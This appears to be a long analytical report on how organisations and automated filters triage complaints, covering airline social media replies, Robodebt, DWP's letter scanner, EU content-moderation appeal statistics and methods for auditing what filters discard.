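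Airlines were more likely to answer customers with more followers. The researchers compared complaints to the same airline on similar subjects and accounted for how busy the airline was, among other things. They report that the odds of a reply were about 5.5 percent higher for a customer with about 2.7 times as many followers.

Follower count has a modest effect for most people. If a typical customer with 180 followers had a 46 percent chance of a reply, an otherwise similar customer with 180,000 would have had about a 55 percent chance. The true gap may be wider, because the paper describes a probit model but converts its results into odds as if the model were logistic. Reading the same figure as a probit result gives the customer with 180,000 followers about a 61 percent chance.

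Fame explains only part of the pattern. The same percentage increase in followers made about three times as much difference below 52 followers as between 52 and 608. Staff may have mistaken nearly empty accounts for spam, which would have disadvantaged people who had joined Twitter just to complain. More followers also meant faster replies, but only above about 600.

Gunarathne and colleagues couldn't tell whether the airlines had a policy of favouring popular customers or staff did it on their own initiative. Some companies did plan to favour them. In 2012 the call-centre firm LiveOps was working on ways to rank customers by their Twitter followers. Twitter's guide for companies later advised them to ask of any such ranking, "If these criteria became public, would they embarrass you?"

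Customers who get a reply may still not get help from someone with authority. The researchers surveyed customers who had received at least two replies from an airline. Of the 559 who answered, only 11 percent thought the airline had solved their problem, and 53 percent felt worse at the end of the exchange. A customer's online influence may affect the result as well as the reply. Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann (2017), in *Whose and What Social Media Complaints Have Happier Resolutions?*, linked it to how customers felt after complaining to one large airline.

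### Race and profile pictures

For *Racial Bias in Customer Service*, the same three researchers analysed more than 57,000 complaints to US airlines and used facial recognition software to classify customers by race from their profile pictures. According to Mantica's *Racial discrimination of airline customers on Twitter*, Black customers were 12 percent less likely to get a reply than similar white customers. The average response rates in Rui's *Racial bias in customer service* (2024) are 49.5 percent for white customers, 50.07 percent for Asian customers and 44.78 percent for Black customers.

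The gap could have come from another difference between the groups, such as what they complained about. To test this, the researchers used models trained on users' last 2,000 tweets to examine complaints where the picture didn't reveal the customer's race. They found no gap among these complaints, which suggests that staff were reacting to the pictures. They therefore recommend hiding customers' pictures from the staff who reply.

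An experiment avoids much of this uncertainty because the researchers control what each company receives. In the study described in Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service*, researchers emailed thousands of US hotels from invented accounts to ask for restaurant recommendations. They found widespread, often subtle discrimination. But these emails weren't complaints, which hotel staff have more reason to ignore.

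### Training a filter on past escalations

Staff made these choices, but a company could build software that repeats them. The easiest way to build a complaint filter is to train a program on thousands of old complaints, and a record of which ones reached a manager, to predict which new ones would. If staff favoured customers with many followers, the program will learn to favour them too, because that makes its predictions more accurate.

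A program trained on past staff decisions may favour well-connected people more strongly than the staff did. Suppose an agency has 2,000 equally deserving complaints, half from people with good connections. In the past, staff forwarded 600 from the well-connected group and 400 from the other. If nothing else in the complaints helps predict whether staff forwarded them, the program trained on this record will score each complaint from the first group at 0.6 and each from the second at 0.4. If the agency then forwards the 1,000 highest-scoring complaints, all of them will come from people with good connections.

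| | Staff | Filter trained on their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Well-connected people forwarded, out of 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Other people forwarded, out of 1,000 | 400 | 0 |

Real complaints differ in many other ways, so the split would rarely be this extreme. But the agency might also retrain the program on its own results, and the new records would contain no forwarded complaints from the second group.

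Hiding follower counts and profile pictures from the program is sensible but may not be enough. Staff who couldn't see a customer's race apparently didn't guess it from a short complaint, but a program trained on biased staff choices could detect clues to race in names, addresses or writing style, even if nobody designed it to. A single complaint contains far fewer clues than a user's last 2,000 tweets, so the agency should test whether this happens rather than assume that it does or doesn't.

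A better solution is to have the program predict which complaints an independent reviewer would uphold, rather than which ones staff used to forward. The agency would need reviewers to decide a random sample of complaints, since its existing records mostly cover the people whom staff chose to help.

### Tone, length and legal vocabulary

Even without biased records, a filter can also favour some people if its designers score complaints on how serious they sound. Suppose two tenants lose their housing payments because of the same payroll error. One writes, "You stopped my rent money and its wrong, ring me." The other asks a chatbot for help and sends three pages that cite the benefit regulations and threaten a tribunal claim. A program that gives points for length and legal terms will rank the second complaint higher, though both tenants have the same case.

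Before chatbots, a letter like the second one usually came from someone with a lawyer, a good education or a lot of patience. None of these makes a complaint well-founded, but an organisation could reasonably expect such a person to take the matter further. Now that AI writes many complaints, legal vocabulary is an even poorer guide.

Suppose 1,000 people complain, 100 of them have good cases, and 300 use AI that adds legal citations. If people with good cases are no more likely than others to use AI, a filter that forwards every letter with a citation will forward 300 complaints, including 30 of the good cases, and miss the other 70. The agency would find as many good cases by drawing 300 letters at random, which would also give people without AI an equal chance. The filter would do somewhat better if AI had also prompted people to include a date or document they would otherwise have left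 out.

Anger can count against people as well. Gunarathne and colleagues grouped the airline complaints by wording. Tweets in extreme language had about 45 percent lower odds of getting a reply than a comparison group, while tweets describing hardship from delayed flights had about 14 percent higher odds. An employee may have good reason not to answer abuse, but someone who has just lost their income may swear because of it.

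In Priest's test, the AI systems gave money to people from different social groups at almost the same rates. A model told to decide on the facts may therefore be fairer than a program that scores style, or one that has learned from employees who disliked being sworn at.

### Choosing people by need

An organisation can openly choose to give priority to people who are in danger. Britain's benefits department tries to do this with the Whitemail scanner, its tool for reading incoming letters. White mail is its term for post that isn't on one of its own forms, such as a handwritten letter.

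The scanner turns each letter into text, removes personal details and looks for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, including suicide risk, domestic abuse and financial hardship. DWP says the scanner then produces a daily list of letters from people who may need urgent help. An analytics team checks the list before passing it to the benefit teams, whose staff can open the original letters and decide what to do. The scanner doesn't decide whether anyone gets a benefit. A related tool sorts the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address.

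This is a better basis for choosing people than followers or a friend at head office, but DWP has published little evidence that the scanner finds the people who need it. The department says the scanner got through its tests "without failure", but the tests were small. If a kind of vulnerability had only 15 test documents, a scanner that typically missed 18 percent of such documents would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding all 15. The developers also used the test documents to adjust the scanner's settings, which makes a perfect score even less informative.

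Critics object that DWP didn't tell claimants that software was scanning their letters. The department later published a description of the scanner in November 2025, but few people look up government software records before writing to it. A claimant who knew about the scanner could mention an eviction date in the first line. Others might exaggerate, which is a reason to keep the exact criteria private but not to hide that the scanner exists.

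Secrecy also makes it almost impossible to challenge the scanner's failure to flag a letter, because the person who wrote it doesn't know that letters are being flagged. DWP's record lists appeals as not applicable because the scanner doesn't affect the award or amount of any benefit, but it can affect how soon someone gets help.

Another objection is that moving some people up the queue moves everyone else down. As in the earlier queue example, each person's extra wait is short if the scanner flags few letters. DWP also says the scanner adds to its existing procedures and does not replace them. The extra wait is most dangerous for people at risk whom the scanner misses.

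Flags that mark a person as vulnerable can also be removed too soon. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that the country's benefits agency stop letting these flags expire automatically, and that staff remove one only after the person, or evidence the person has provided, confirms that the problem is over.

The Oversight Board has proposed a similar priority for people facing violence. It wants social media companies to set up dedicated channels for high-risk targets, including journalists and human rights defenders. Such a channel would have let the journalist in its case report the threats without needing a friend at Meta. A woman whose former partner threatens to kill her may be in just as much danger, but a channel that selects people by profession could leave her out.

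### Robodebt

A complaint that reaches someone with authority may still achieve little if that person can correct only one case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the Royal Commission investigated, is an example. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to reclaim benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their income.

The software compared what people had told the department with what their employers had told the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the software generally spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her employer's record showed A$13,000 for the year. The software could divide this by 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits,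 and bill her for the supposed overpayment.

The law required the department to use people's actual income in each fortnight. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, though the department's own data showed that fewer than one client in ten had a stable fortnightly income.

The department had also made it harder to object. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of letters so that people would have to respond online, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 of these income differences a year by contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer.

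Some people nevertheless reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that raising debts by averaging income was unlawful. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the relevant law.

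The department neither appealed Carney's rulings nor changed its method. Each ruling bound it only in the case of the person who had complained. In the Commission's words, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", and it went on averaging other people's income.

The tribunal heard these first-stage cases in private and published only its second-stage decisions, so an appeal would have made the dispute public. By not appealing, officials avoided both a binding ruling and public attention. People with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing that hundreds of others had already won.

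When a case reached the Federal Court, the department recalculated the debt from the person's actual income instead of letting the test case go ahead. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a former manager told the Commission the department still considered averaging valid at the time. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked why the department hadn't defended that view in court if it was so confident.

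Outside pressure had again solved one person's problem and left the cause in place, as successful appeals did with the Colombian police cartoon.

### Whether software would have noticed

Robodebt's software created the debts, but people decided which rulings to appeal, which case to settle and which legal advice to set aside. No AI sorted these complaints, so Robodebt is not evidence of how often an AI filter would make the same mistake.

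The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, never read a key tribunal ruling from 2017. Software might have helped in this respect, since it could have grouped the tribunal's rulings by the reason the department lost and shown her within minutes that hundreds concerned averaging.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that the Commission found neither of the two responsible departments had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. The Commission recommended creating one and publishing first-stage rulings with significant legal conclusions. These recommendations would also suit complaint filters. A filter that finds a well-founded complaint could alert whoever is responsible for the rule, as well as the clerk who handles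 the case.

But a better alert system wouldn't necessarily have stopped Robodebt, because officials had already received several warnings. In 2014 government lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. The proposal that went to the cabinet didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that how the department assessed income wouldn't change. In August 2018 outside lawyers advised in a draft that the method was impermissible, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

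AI could also make it cheaper for an agency to hide a fault by settling with the people most likely to sue. The average Robodebt debt was about A$2,200. Suppose an agency has raised 10,000 debts of that size by an unlawful method, and 100 people hire lawyers. The agency can cancel those 100 debts for A$220,000 and still pursue the remaining A$21.8 million. A program trained to keep legal costs down could learn to identify likely litigants and settle with them early. The cases that might have exposed the method would then never reach a judge, even if no one had ordered a cover-up.

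There is no evidence that the Australian government used such a program, but its agencies were slow to learn from the cases they lost. In 2024 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide approach to using tribunal results to improve their decisions. That August, a ruling by the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated a different set of debts, which also depended on how the department divided people's earnings between periods. In October the department announced that it would keep following its own interpretation of the law. This time both the ruling and the department's refusal to follow it were public, so other people with the same kind of debt could use them.

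## Whether later review corrects what the sorting missed

Defenders of an imperfect complaint filter can argue that its mistakes needn't do lasting harm, since a person whose complaint the software wrongly rejects can take it to somebody else. Robodebt partly supports this argument, because hundreds of Australians who reached the tribunal won their cases.

The EU has the most data for testing this defence. Users there can complain to a platform about its moderation decisions, and they can also take those decisions to an independent out-of-court dispute body certified under the Digital Services Act. Users pay little or nothing, the platforms cover the costs, and the rulings aren't binding.

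### Fifty million reversals

In the law's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 39.1 percent rate mentioned earlier comes from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, one person's analysis, and covers only the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints).

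The gap between the two rates may depend largely on which complaints each total includes. The analysis leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because Google didn't disclose their outcomes. Counting them all as unsuccessful would lower the half-year's rate to 28 percent.

Companies report similar rates. According to Meta (2025), Facebook restored about 35 percent of the removed posts whose authors complained in the first half of 2025, and about 23 percent of the closed accounts (861,537 of 3.8 million). Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42 percent of users' appeals.

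Internal complaints therefore correct many decisions, and abolishing them would leave millions of people worse off. But a complaint filter operates at this same stage. When Facebook restores an account, the complaint has already got past whatever sorted it. The filter's mistakes are among the complaints that fail, which numbered about 27.6 million in the second half of 2025, and only a further step of review can correct them.

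Platforms decide many complaints quickly. Half of the Facebook and Instagram users who contested a restriction on their content or account got a decision within 54 minutes. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, filed test complaints with five platforms. In 2024 TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 76 percent of them, according to HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025). HateAid suspects automation, and EU law forbids platforms from using software alone to decide complaints. But people can also work fast, so the timing doesn't establish whether people or software made the decisions.

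### What a high reversal rate can mean

A platform that reverses 39 percent of contested decisions may have a good appeals process or poor first decisions.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded complaints | 400 | 750 |
| Well-founded complaints upheld | 380 | 375 |
| Other complaints upheld | 11 | 16 |
| Reversal rate | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Well-founded complaints rejected | 20 | 375 |

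Reviewers at Platform A recognise 95 percent of the well-founded complaints and those at Platform B recognise only half, yet both companies would publish the same reversal rate.

Facebook's figures by language are ambiguous in the same way. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of its software's decisions that it later reverses. For Facebook posts in the first half of 2025, the rate was 23.1 percent in Italian and 6.0 percent in Romanian. The software may be much worse at Italian, or Italian speakers may complain more. Meta cautions that some restorations don't correct errors, and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

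Online shops reverse far more of their contested decisions. In the second half of 2025, the fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent and Google Shopping 90.3 percent. Some sellers may have won by sending a document that the company didn't have when it first decided. If that doesn't explain most reversals, rates this high suggest that the first decisions were careless, and sellers who didn't complain probably lost listings for no good reason.

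A company can also report a low error rate and still reverse many of its decisions. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025, when the company removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If 0.8 percent of those removals were mistakes, TikTok made about 222,000 mistakes. In the following half-year, it reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million. This is probably because the complaints covered many decisions outside the 27.8 million removals, or because TikTok doesn't count every reversal as a mistake. Users therefore can't judge from the accuracy figure whether a complaint is worth making.

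### One dispute for every 1,800 rejections

Few people pursue a complaint further after a platform rejects it. In the second half of 2025, users took 14,989 disputes about the largest platforms to outside bodies, roughly one for every 1,800 complaints the platforms had rejected.

If the platforms were wrong about only 1 percent of those rejections, they made 276,000 mistakes. Even if all 14,989 disputes had been about these mistakes and all had succeeded, the outside bodies would have corrected about 5 percent of them.

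The bodies decided 7,770 disputes in that period and ruled against the platform in 6,641 of them, or 85.5 percent. Many of these rulings probably had nothing to do with whether the platform was right, so the percentage is not a reliable measure of how often platforms get contested decisions wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may make a default decision in the user's favour. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions, including 7,378 defaults. In the other 2,907, the centre's staff saw the content and overturned the platform's decision 59 percent of the time. With the defaults included, 88 percent of the centre's decisions went against the platforms.

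The same arithmetic could explain the overall figure. If outside bodies overturned 59 percent of the decisions they examined and users won all the remaining cases by default, defaults would need to make up about 65 percent of rulings to produce the overall 85.5 percent.

The figure was much lower in the first half of 2025, when outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. Facebook alone reported 491 rulings in that period, 295 of them against it. Appeals Centre Europe began to accept disputes about account suspensions only in June 2025, and most of its default decisions come from those disputes. The jump to 85.5 percent therefore more likely reflects new kinds of dispute than much worse moderation.

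A second dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, had a smaller gap. It found against platforms in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded and in 72.1 percent of those where it reviewed the substance, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the five people who wrote it work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

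As with Britain's benefit appeals, even the figures from full reviews don't measure the error rate, because people who persist aren't typical. Suppose a platform rejects 10,000 complaints, 500 of them well-founded. Ten people with well-founded complaints and seven of the others go to an outside body. If the body judges every case correctly, it overturns 10 of 17 decisions, or 59 percent, although only 5 percent of the platform's rejections were wrong. The other 490 people with well-founded complaints get no remedy.

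### Why account bans rarely get a full review

Users have sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, and more than 5,000 were within its remit. It has received the content it needed to conduct a full, independent review in fewer than 150 cases, about 1% of all requests.

| Dispute | Within remit | Full reviews | Overturned on full review |
|---|---|---|---|
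| Account suspended | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| Post removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

When somebody objects to a post that is still online, the centre's staff can usually open the link. For a closed account, they have to ask the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the user's profile description. In *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, the centre's chief executive, Hughes (2026), describes platforms as "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of cases.

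The request may be part of the difficulty, because there may be no single post to send to an outside reviewer. Meta closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and listed 106.3 million of them under "account integrity", which presumably means mostly fake accounts. The evidence against such an account may be a pattern of logins or messages, in which case the reviewer would need the log of what the software detected.

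Platforms also dispute the conditions for sharing data. Columbia Gorge News reported that YouTube sent the centre nothing in its first months, and that a spokesperson said the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has started to send content. For now, a suspended user can win by default and still not get the account back. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards, which could reduce the number of defaults.

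The 35 percent covers only reviewed cases, so it does not mean that a third of all suspensions are wrong. These are cases where a platform found and sent the content, and they may have been the easiest to defend. Users also had to know that the dispute body existed.

Some people can't use this route. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Athenia Rodney would have been ineligible on both grounds, even if she had lived in the EU. Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's dispute body also rejected cases about accounts that platforms had suspended after a hack, because it couldn't identify a distinct decision to challenge.

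### Rulings that platforms don't carry out

Platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith, but they can reject the bodies' rulings. Meta reports that Facebook implemented 32 percent of these rulings in the first half of 2025. If that is a share of the 295 rulings against Facebook, it implemented about 94. In the same six months, Facebook restored more than 860,000 accounts through its own complaint system.

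User Rights found that complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and fewer than 7 percent at Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where the platform gave in early and cases where it followed a ruling. Some complainants are wrong, so the rate shouldn't be 100 percent, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap between TikTok and Meta.

In 35.8 percent of the cases that the dispute body User Rights completed, the platform corrected its decision at the start of the proceedings, after User Rights had passed on the user's explanation and invited a response. An outside request can therefore produce a correction without a ruling, perhaps because it brings the case to someone who reads the explanation properly.

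Appeals Centre Europe has less complete data on what happens after its rulings. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In one case that did get a result, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026. The centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is a long wait for someone who runs a business from their account, as Camille Hanson does.

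### A test on posts that lawyers judged illegal

Reversal rates don't show how many well-founded complaints fail, because nobody has established which complaints were well-founded. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Qualified lawyers had checked each post and judged it very likely illegal, so if they were right, every report and every complaint should have succeeded.

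The platforms removed 44 percent of the posts after a simple report in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. HateAid then filed 134 internal complaints about posts that had stayed up. These succeeded 24 percent of the time in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

HateAid also took 50 cases to outside bodies. Half were still undecided after 90 days, the normal limit. When a body told a platform to remove a post, the post came down about 65 percent of the time. After HateAid had taken every step it could, 57 percent of the 301 posts were gone. Later review had removed roughly a fifth of the posts left up after the first reports.

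YouTube had no complaint procedure for comments that users had reported, so HateAid couldn't contest YouTube's decisions on them internally. HateAid got a decision in one of the 25 cases it took to dispute bodies in Malta and Austria. Another dispute body, User Rights, confirmed that the content was illegal in all the cases it closed, and 73 percent of that content came down. The quality of later review therefore depended heavily on which body received the case.

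Facebook became faster and less accurate by this measure. In 2024 half of HateAid's complaints to Facebook took more than seven days, and 37.5 percent succeeded. In 2025 Facebook decided 94 percent within three days, and 6 percent succeeded. Greater automation could explain both changes, but Meta also relaxed its content rules in January 2025, and reviewers may have applied the new rules to posts that were still illegal. Speed alone doesn't explain poor results, since X decided 88 percent of complaints within an hour and the share that succeeded stayed near 20 percent in both years.

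HateAid campaigns on behalf of victims, and its own lawyers decided which answers were right. It says the results aren't representative. They concern posts that platforms left up, and people who complain about those succeed less often than people who contest the removal of their own posts. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, about 10 percent of complaints about posts left up led to a removal, while 35 percent of complaints about removed posts succeeded. HateAid's figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many banned users fail to get their accounts back.

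### Nurses who overruled the software

An organisation can also have a person check the software's decision before it takes effect. Dutch researchers measured how well this worked for 2,023 people who phoned out-of-hours medical services with chest discomfort between 2014 and 2016. A nurse asked questions from a triage program and entered the answers, and the program suggested how urgent the case was. Experts had written its rules, so it was much simpler than a modern language model. The nurse could overrule it, often after consulting a doctor.

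The researchers then checked the callers' medical records and found that 285 had a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening condition. The program had rated 27 percent of these callers (about 76 people) too low to be seen within an hour. After the nurses' changes, 14 percent (41 people) still had too low a rating.

The nurses found more of the callers in danger by being more cautious. They changed 13 percent of the program's ratings, mostly upwards, and the share of callers rated urgent rose from 59.7 to 68.5 percent. That is about 178 more people, roughly 35 of whom were in danger. Picking 178 people at random from those the program considered less urgent would have found about 17 in danger, so the nurses did about twice as well as chance. But they also gave about 143 people an urgent rating they didn't need.

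This is good evidence that people can correct software's mistakes in favourable conditions. The nurses spoke to every caller, so they had information that the program's questions might not capture. They also had strong reasons to avoid a miss, since missed heart attacks are a leading cause of malpractice claims. An official who reviews a rejected complaint by reading the file has neither advantage, unless the agency lets her phone the complainant and holds her responsible for what she overlooks.

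In the 41 remaining cases, some nurses may have deferred to the program, while others may have reached the same wrong conclusion themselves. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask some nurses for a rating before they saw the program's. The GPT-4.1 experiment described earlier made a similar comparison with an AI reviewer. Hiding the first verdict helped, but the reviewer still left most of the mistakes uncorrected.

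### Getting the complaint to the reviewer

The Dutch nurses and the EU's dispute bodies worked under very different conditions. One way to compare them is to split later review into three factors. Let *r* be the share of the software's mistakes that reach a reviewer, *f* the share of those that the reviewer recognises, and *c* the share of the reviewer's findings that the organisation carries out. The share of mistakes that later review corrects is:

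*r* × *f* × *c*

Every call reached a nurse and the nurse's rating was final, so *r* and *c* were both 1. On balance, the nurses corrected about 46 percent of the program's dangerous underratings, so *f* was about 0.46.

In the earlier example, only 10 of the 500 people with wrongly rejected complaints went to an outside body, so *r* was 0.02. If the body recognises 90 percent of the mistakes it sees and the platform carries out 65 percent of its rulings, about six people get a correction. Perfect reviewers would raise that to six or seven, and a platform that carried out every ruling would raise it to nine. If 50 of the 500 reached the body instead of 10, about 29 would get a correction with the same reviewers and the same platform.

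Dispute bodies have become easier to reach. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it covered more platforms and subjects and partly because organisations sent cases in bulk. It wants platforms to mention dispute bodies in their internal appeals and in notices explaining decisions, so that users learn about this option when they need it.

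Such a notice doesn't help people who were turned away without a decision. The tenant who gave up on the benefits agency's chatbot would still be without her housing payment even if the agency doubled its reviewers, gave them full authority and followed all their rulings.

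## How to find out what a complaint filter discards

An organisation can't tell what share of its filter's mistakes later review corrects unless it knows how many the filter made, and it usually doesn't. Someone has to examine a complaint to find out whether it is well-founded, and the filter determines which complaints get examined. When the filter closes a well-founded complaint, the record looks the same as it would for an unfounded one.

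Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the true answer for a case. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues use the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases them, so nobody learns which jailed defendants would have turned up. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, to 1983. If only patients who screen positive get the definitive test, the screening seems to miss nobody.

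The same thing happens with complaints. The agency whose filter flagged 1,160 of 10,000 complaints received 200 serious ones. The filter flagged 180 of them and closed the other 20. If the agency calculates sensitivity from only the complaints its staff examined, it gets 100 percent instead of the true 90 percent.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. The most lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the court can see what those people did after release. This could work in an office where some clerks forward more complaints than others, but not where one program applies the same cut-off to every complaint.

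Statistical corrections have a similar limit. Researchers can often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents, but if a filter closes every low-scoring complaint, the sample has no such cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is risky for complaints, because officials may agree only because they all misread a rule in the same way.

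### Retraining on escalated complaints

Suppose a filter treats every complaint that mentions wages as a change of circumstances and closes it. Staff never see these complaints, so they never uphold one. If the agency retrains the filter only on escalated complaints, the new version has no examples to correct the mistake. If the agency adds the closed complaints to the training data and labels them unfounded, the new version learns that mentioning wages is a sign that a complaint is unfounded.

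The data behind DWP's urgent-message tool have a version of the second problem, because the roughly 5.4 million messages counted as non-urgent could include urgent ones that lacked the keywords staff looked for.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining a model only on the cases it accepts can lead to the worst result the model allows. In their example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have one trait and the rest have its opposite. The lender's model accepts only the smaller group. Because they all repay, retraining strengthens the link between their trait and repayment, and the model gives everyone else a higher probability of default. Training on outcomes for all applicants would remove the link, and the model would accept everyone.

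The example is artificial because the model has only one number to adjust, and a more flexible model might not go so far wrong. To fix the problem, Valdrighi and colleagues also propose assuming the worst about rejected applicants, within plausible limits. In their lending simulation, this worked nearly as well as knowing every outcome. But someone has to supply the limits, and an agency that has never examined a closed complaint has no basis for setting limits on the share that are well-founded.

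Replacing the filter doesn't avoid the problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system come from the system it is meant to improve on.

### Reading a random sample of closed complaints

The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of closed complaints. Suppose the agency's staff read 300 of its 8,840 closed complaints and find no serious ones. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* complaints contains no serious ones, the true rate of serious complaints could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that is 1 percent, or about 88 complaints.

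The rule comes from the chance that a sample contains no misses when the true rate is *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, this is about 5 percent, the usual cut-off for ruling out a possibility. The agency found 180 serious complaints and could have missed up to 88, so its filter's sensitivity could be from 67 to 100 percent.

The table shows the chance of finding at least one missed complaint for this filter and for the weaker one, which caught 46 percent of serious complaints and closed the other 108.

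| Closed complaints read | Time at ten minutes each | If 20 are serious | If 108 are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | 20% | 71% |
| 300 | 50 hours | 50% | 98% |
| 600 | 100 hours | 76% | Over 99% |
| 1,230 | 205 hours | 95% | Over 99% |

A sample of 300 will almost certainly include some of the weak filter's mistakes, but it has only an even chance of including any of the better filter's. Small samples can be combined. If staff read 300 complaints a month for a year without finding a mistake, the mistake rate is probably below 0.08 percent, or about seven complaints a month, provided nobody changed the filter during that year.

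Staff can find more misses by concentrating on complaints that scored just below the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 of the closed complaints fall in this group, including 15 of the 20 serious ones. Reading all 1,000 would find those 15, while reading 1,230 closed complaints at random would find about three. But the agency would learn nothing about the other five, which scored well below the cut-off, so it also needs a random sample of the rest.

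The readers must also have enough evidence to recognise a miss. If they recognise only half the misses they see, they need to read about 2,300 complaints instead of 1,230 for the same chance of identifying one. To get that evidence, they may have to phone people and ask for documents, which takes much longer than ten minutes.

An organisation could meet a sampling requirement without learning much. It could exclude complaints closed as duplicates or as unidentifiable from the sample, though many of the mistakes may be among them. It could also show the people reading the sample the filter's reasons before they decide, or publish only the percentage of closures that were correct, such as 99.8 percent.

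### Sending some complaints past the filter

An organisation can also pick a fixed share of complaints at random and send them straight to a person. The filter still scores them, but nobody acts on the scores. These complaints are therefore an unbiased sample of everything that arrives. Staff also investigate them while the facts are fresh, before the complainant has missed a deadline or given up.

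The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* similarly recommends that agencies "regularly hold a sample of cases for human decision-making", independently of the automated system, though it doesn't specify a sample size. It also tells agencies to review false negatives as well as false positives.

Serious complaints are rare, so this method is slow. If the agency receives 10,000 complaints a month and 2 percent bypass the filter, staff investigate 200, of which about four are serious. Collecting 100 serious complaints, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent to within about six points, would take about 25 months. If each investigation takes an hour, the bypass adds about 177 hours of work a month, since the filter would have forwarded 23 of the 200 anyway. The bypass also gives the agency training data that the filter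 didn't select.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already does this in its fraud checks. People waiting for a first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, and a program picks out risky requests for staff to examine. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff also receive a control group of randomly chosen requests. They don't see a risk rating and aren't told that the program referred a case, so they have less reason to treat the two groups differently.

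DWP reports that the program is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random control group. If that group represents all requests, the share of fraud the program catches is about three times the share of requests it flags. A program that flagged 5 percent of requests would catch about 15 percent of the fraud, and one that flagged 20 percent would catch about 60 percent. DWP withholds the scale of the program's use, so outsiders can't calculate how much fraud it misses.

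A control group also doesn't guarantee that a program keeps working. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP has since admitted the program needs retraining and disproportionately flags overseas claimants.

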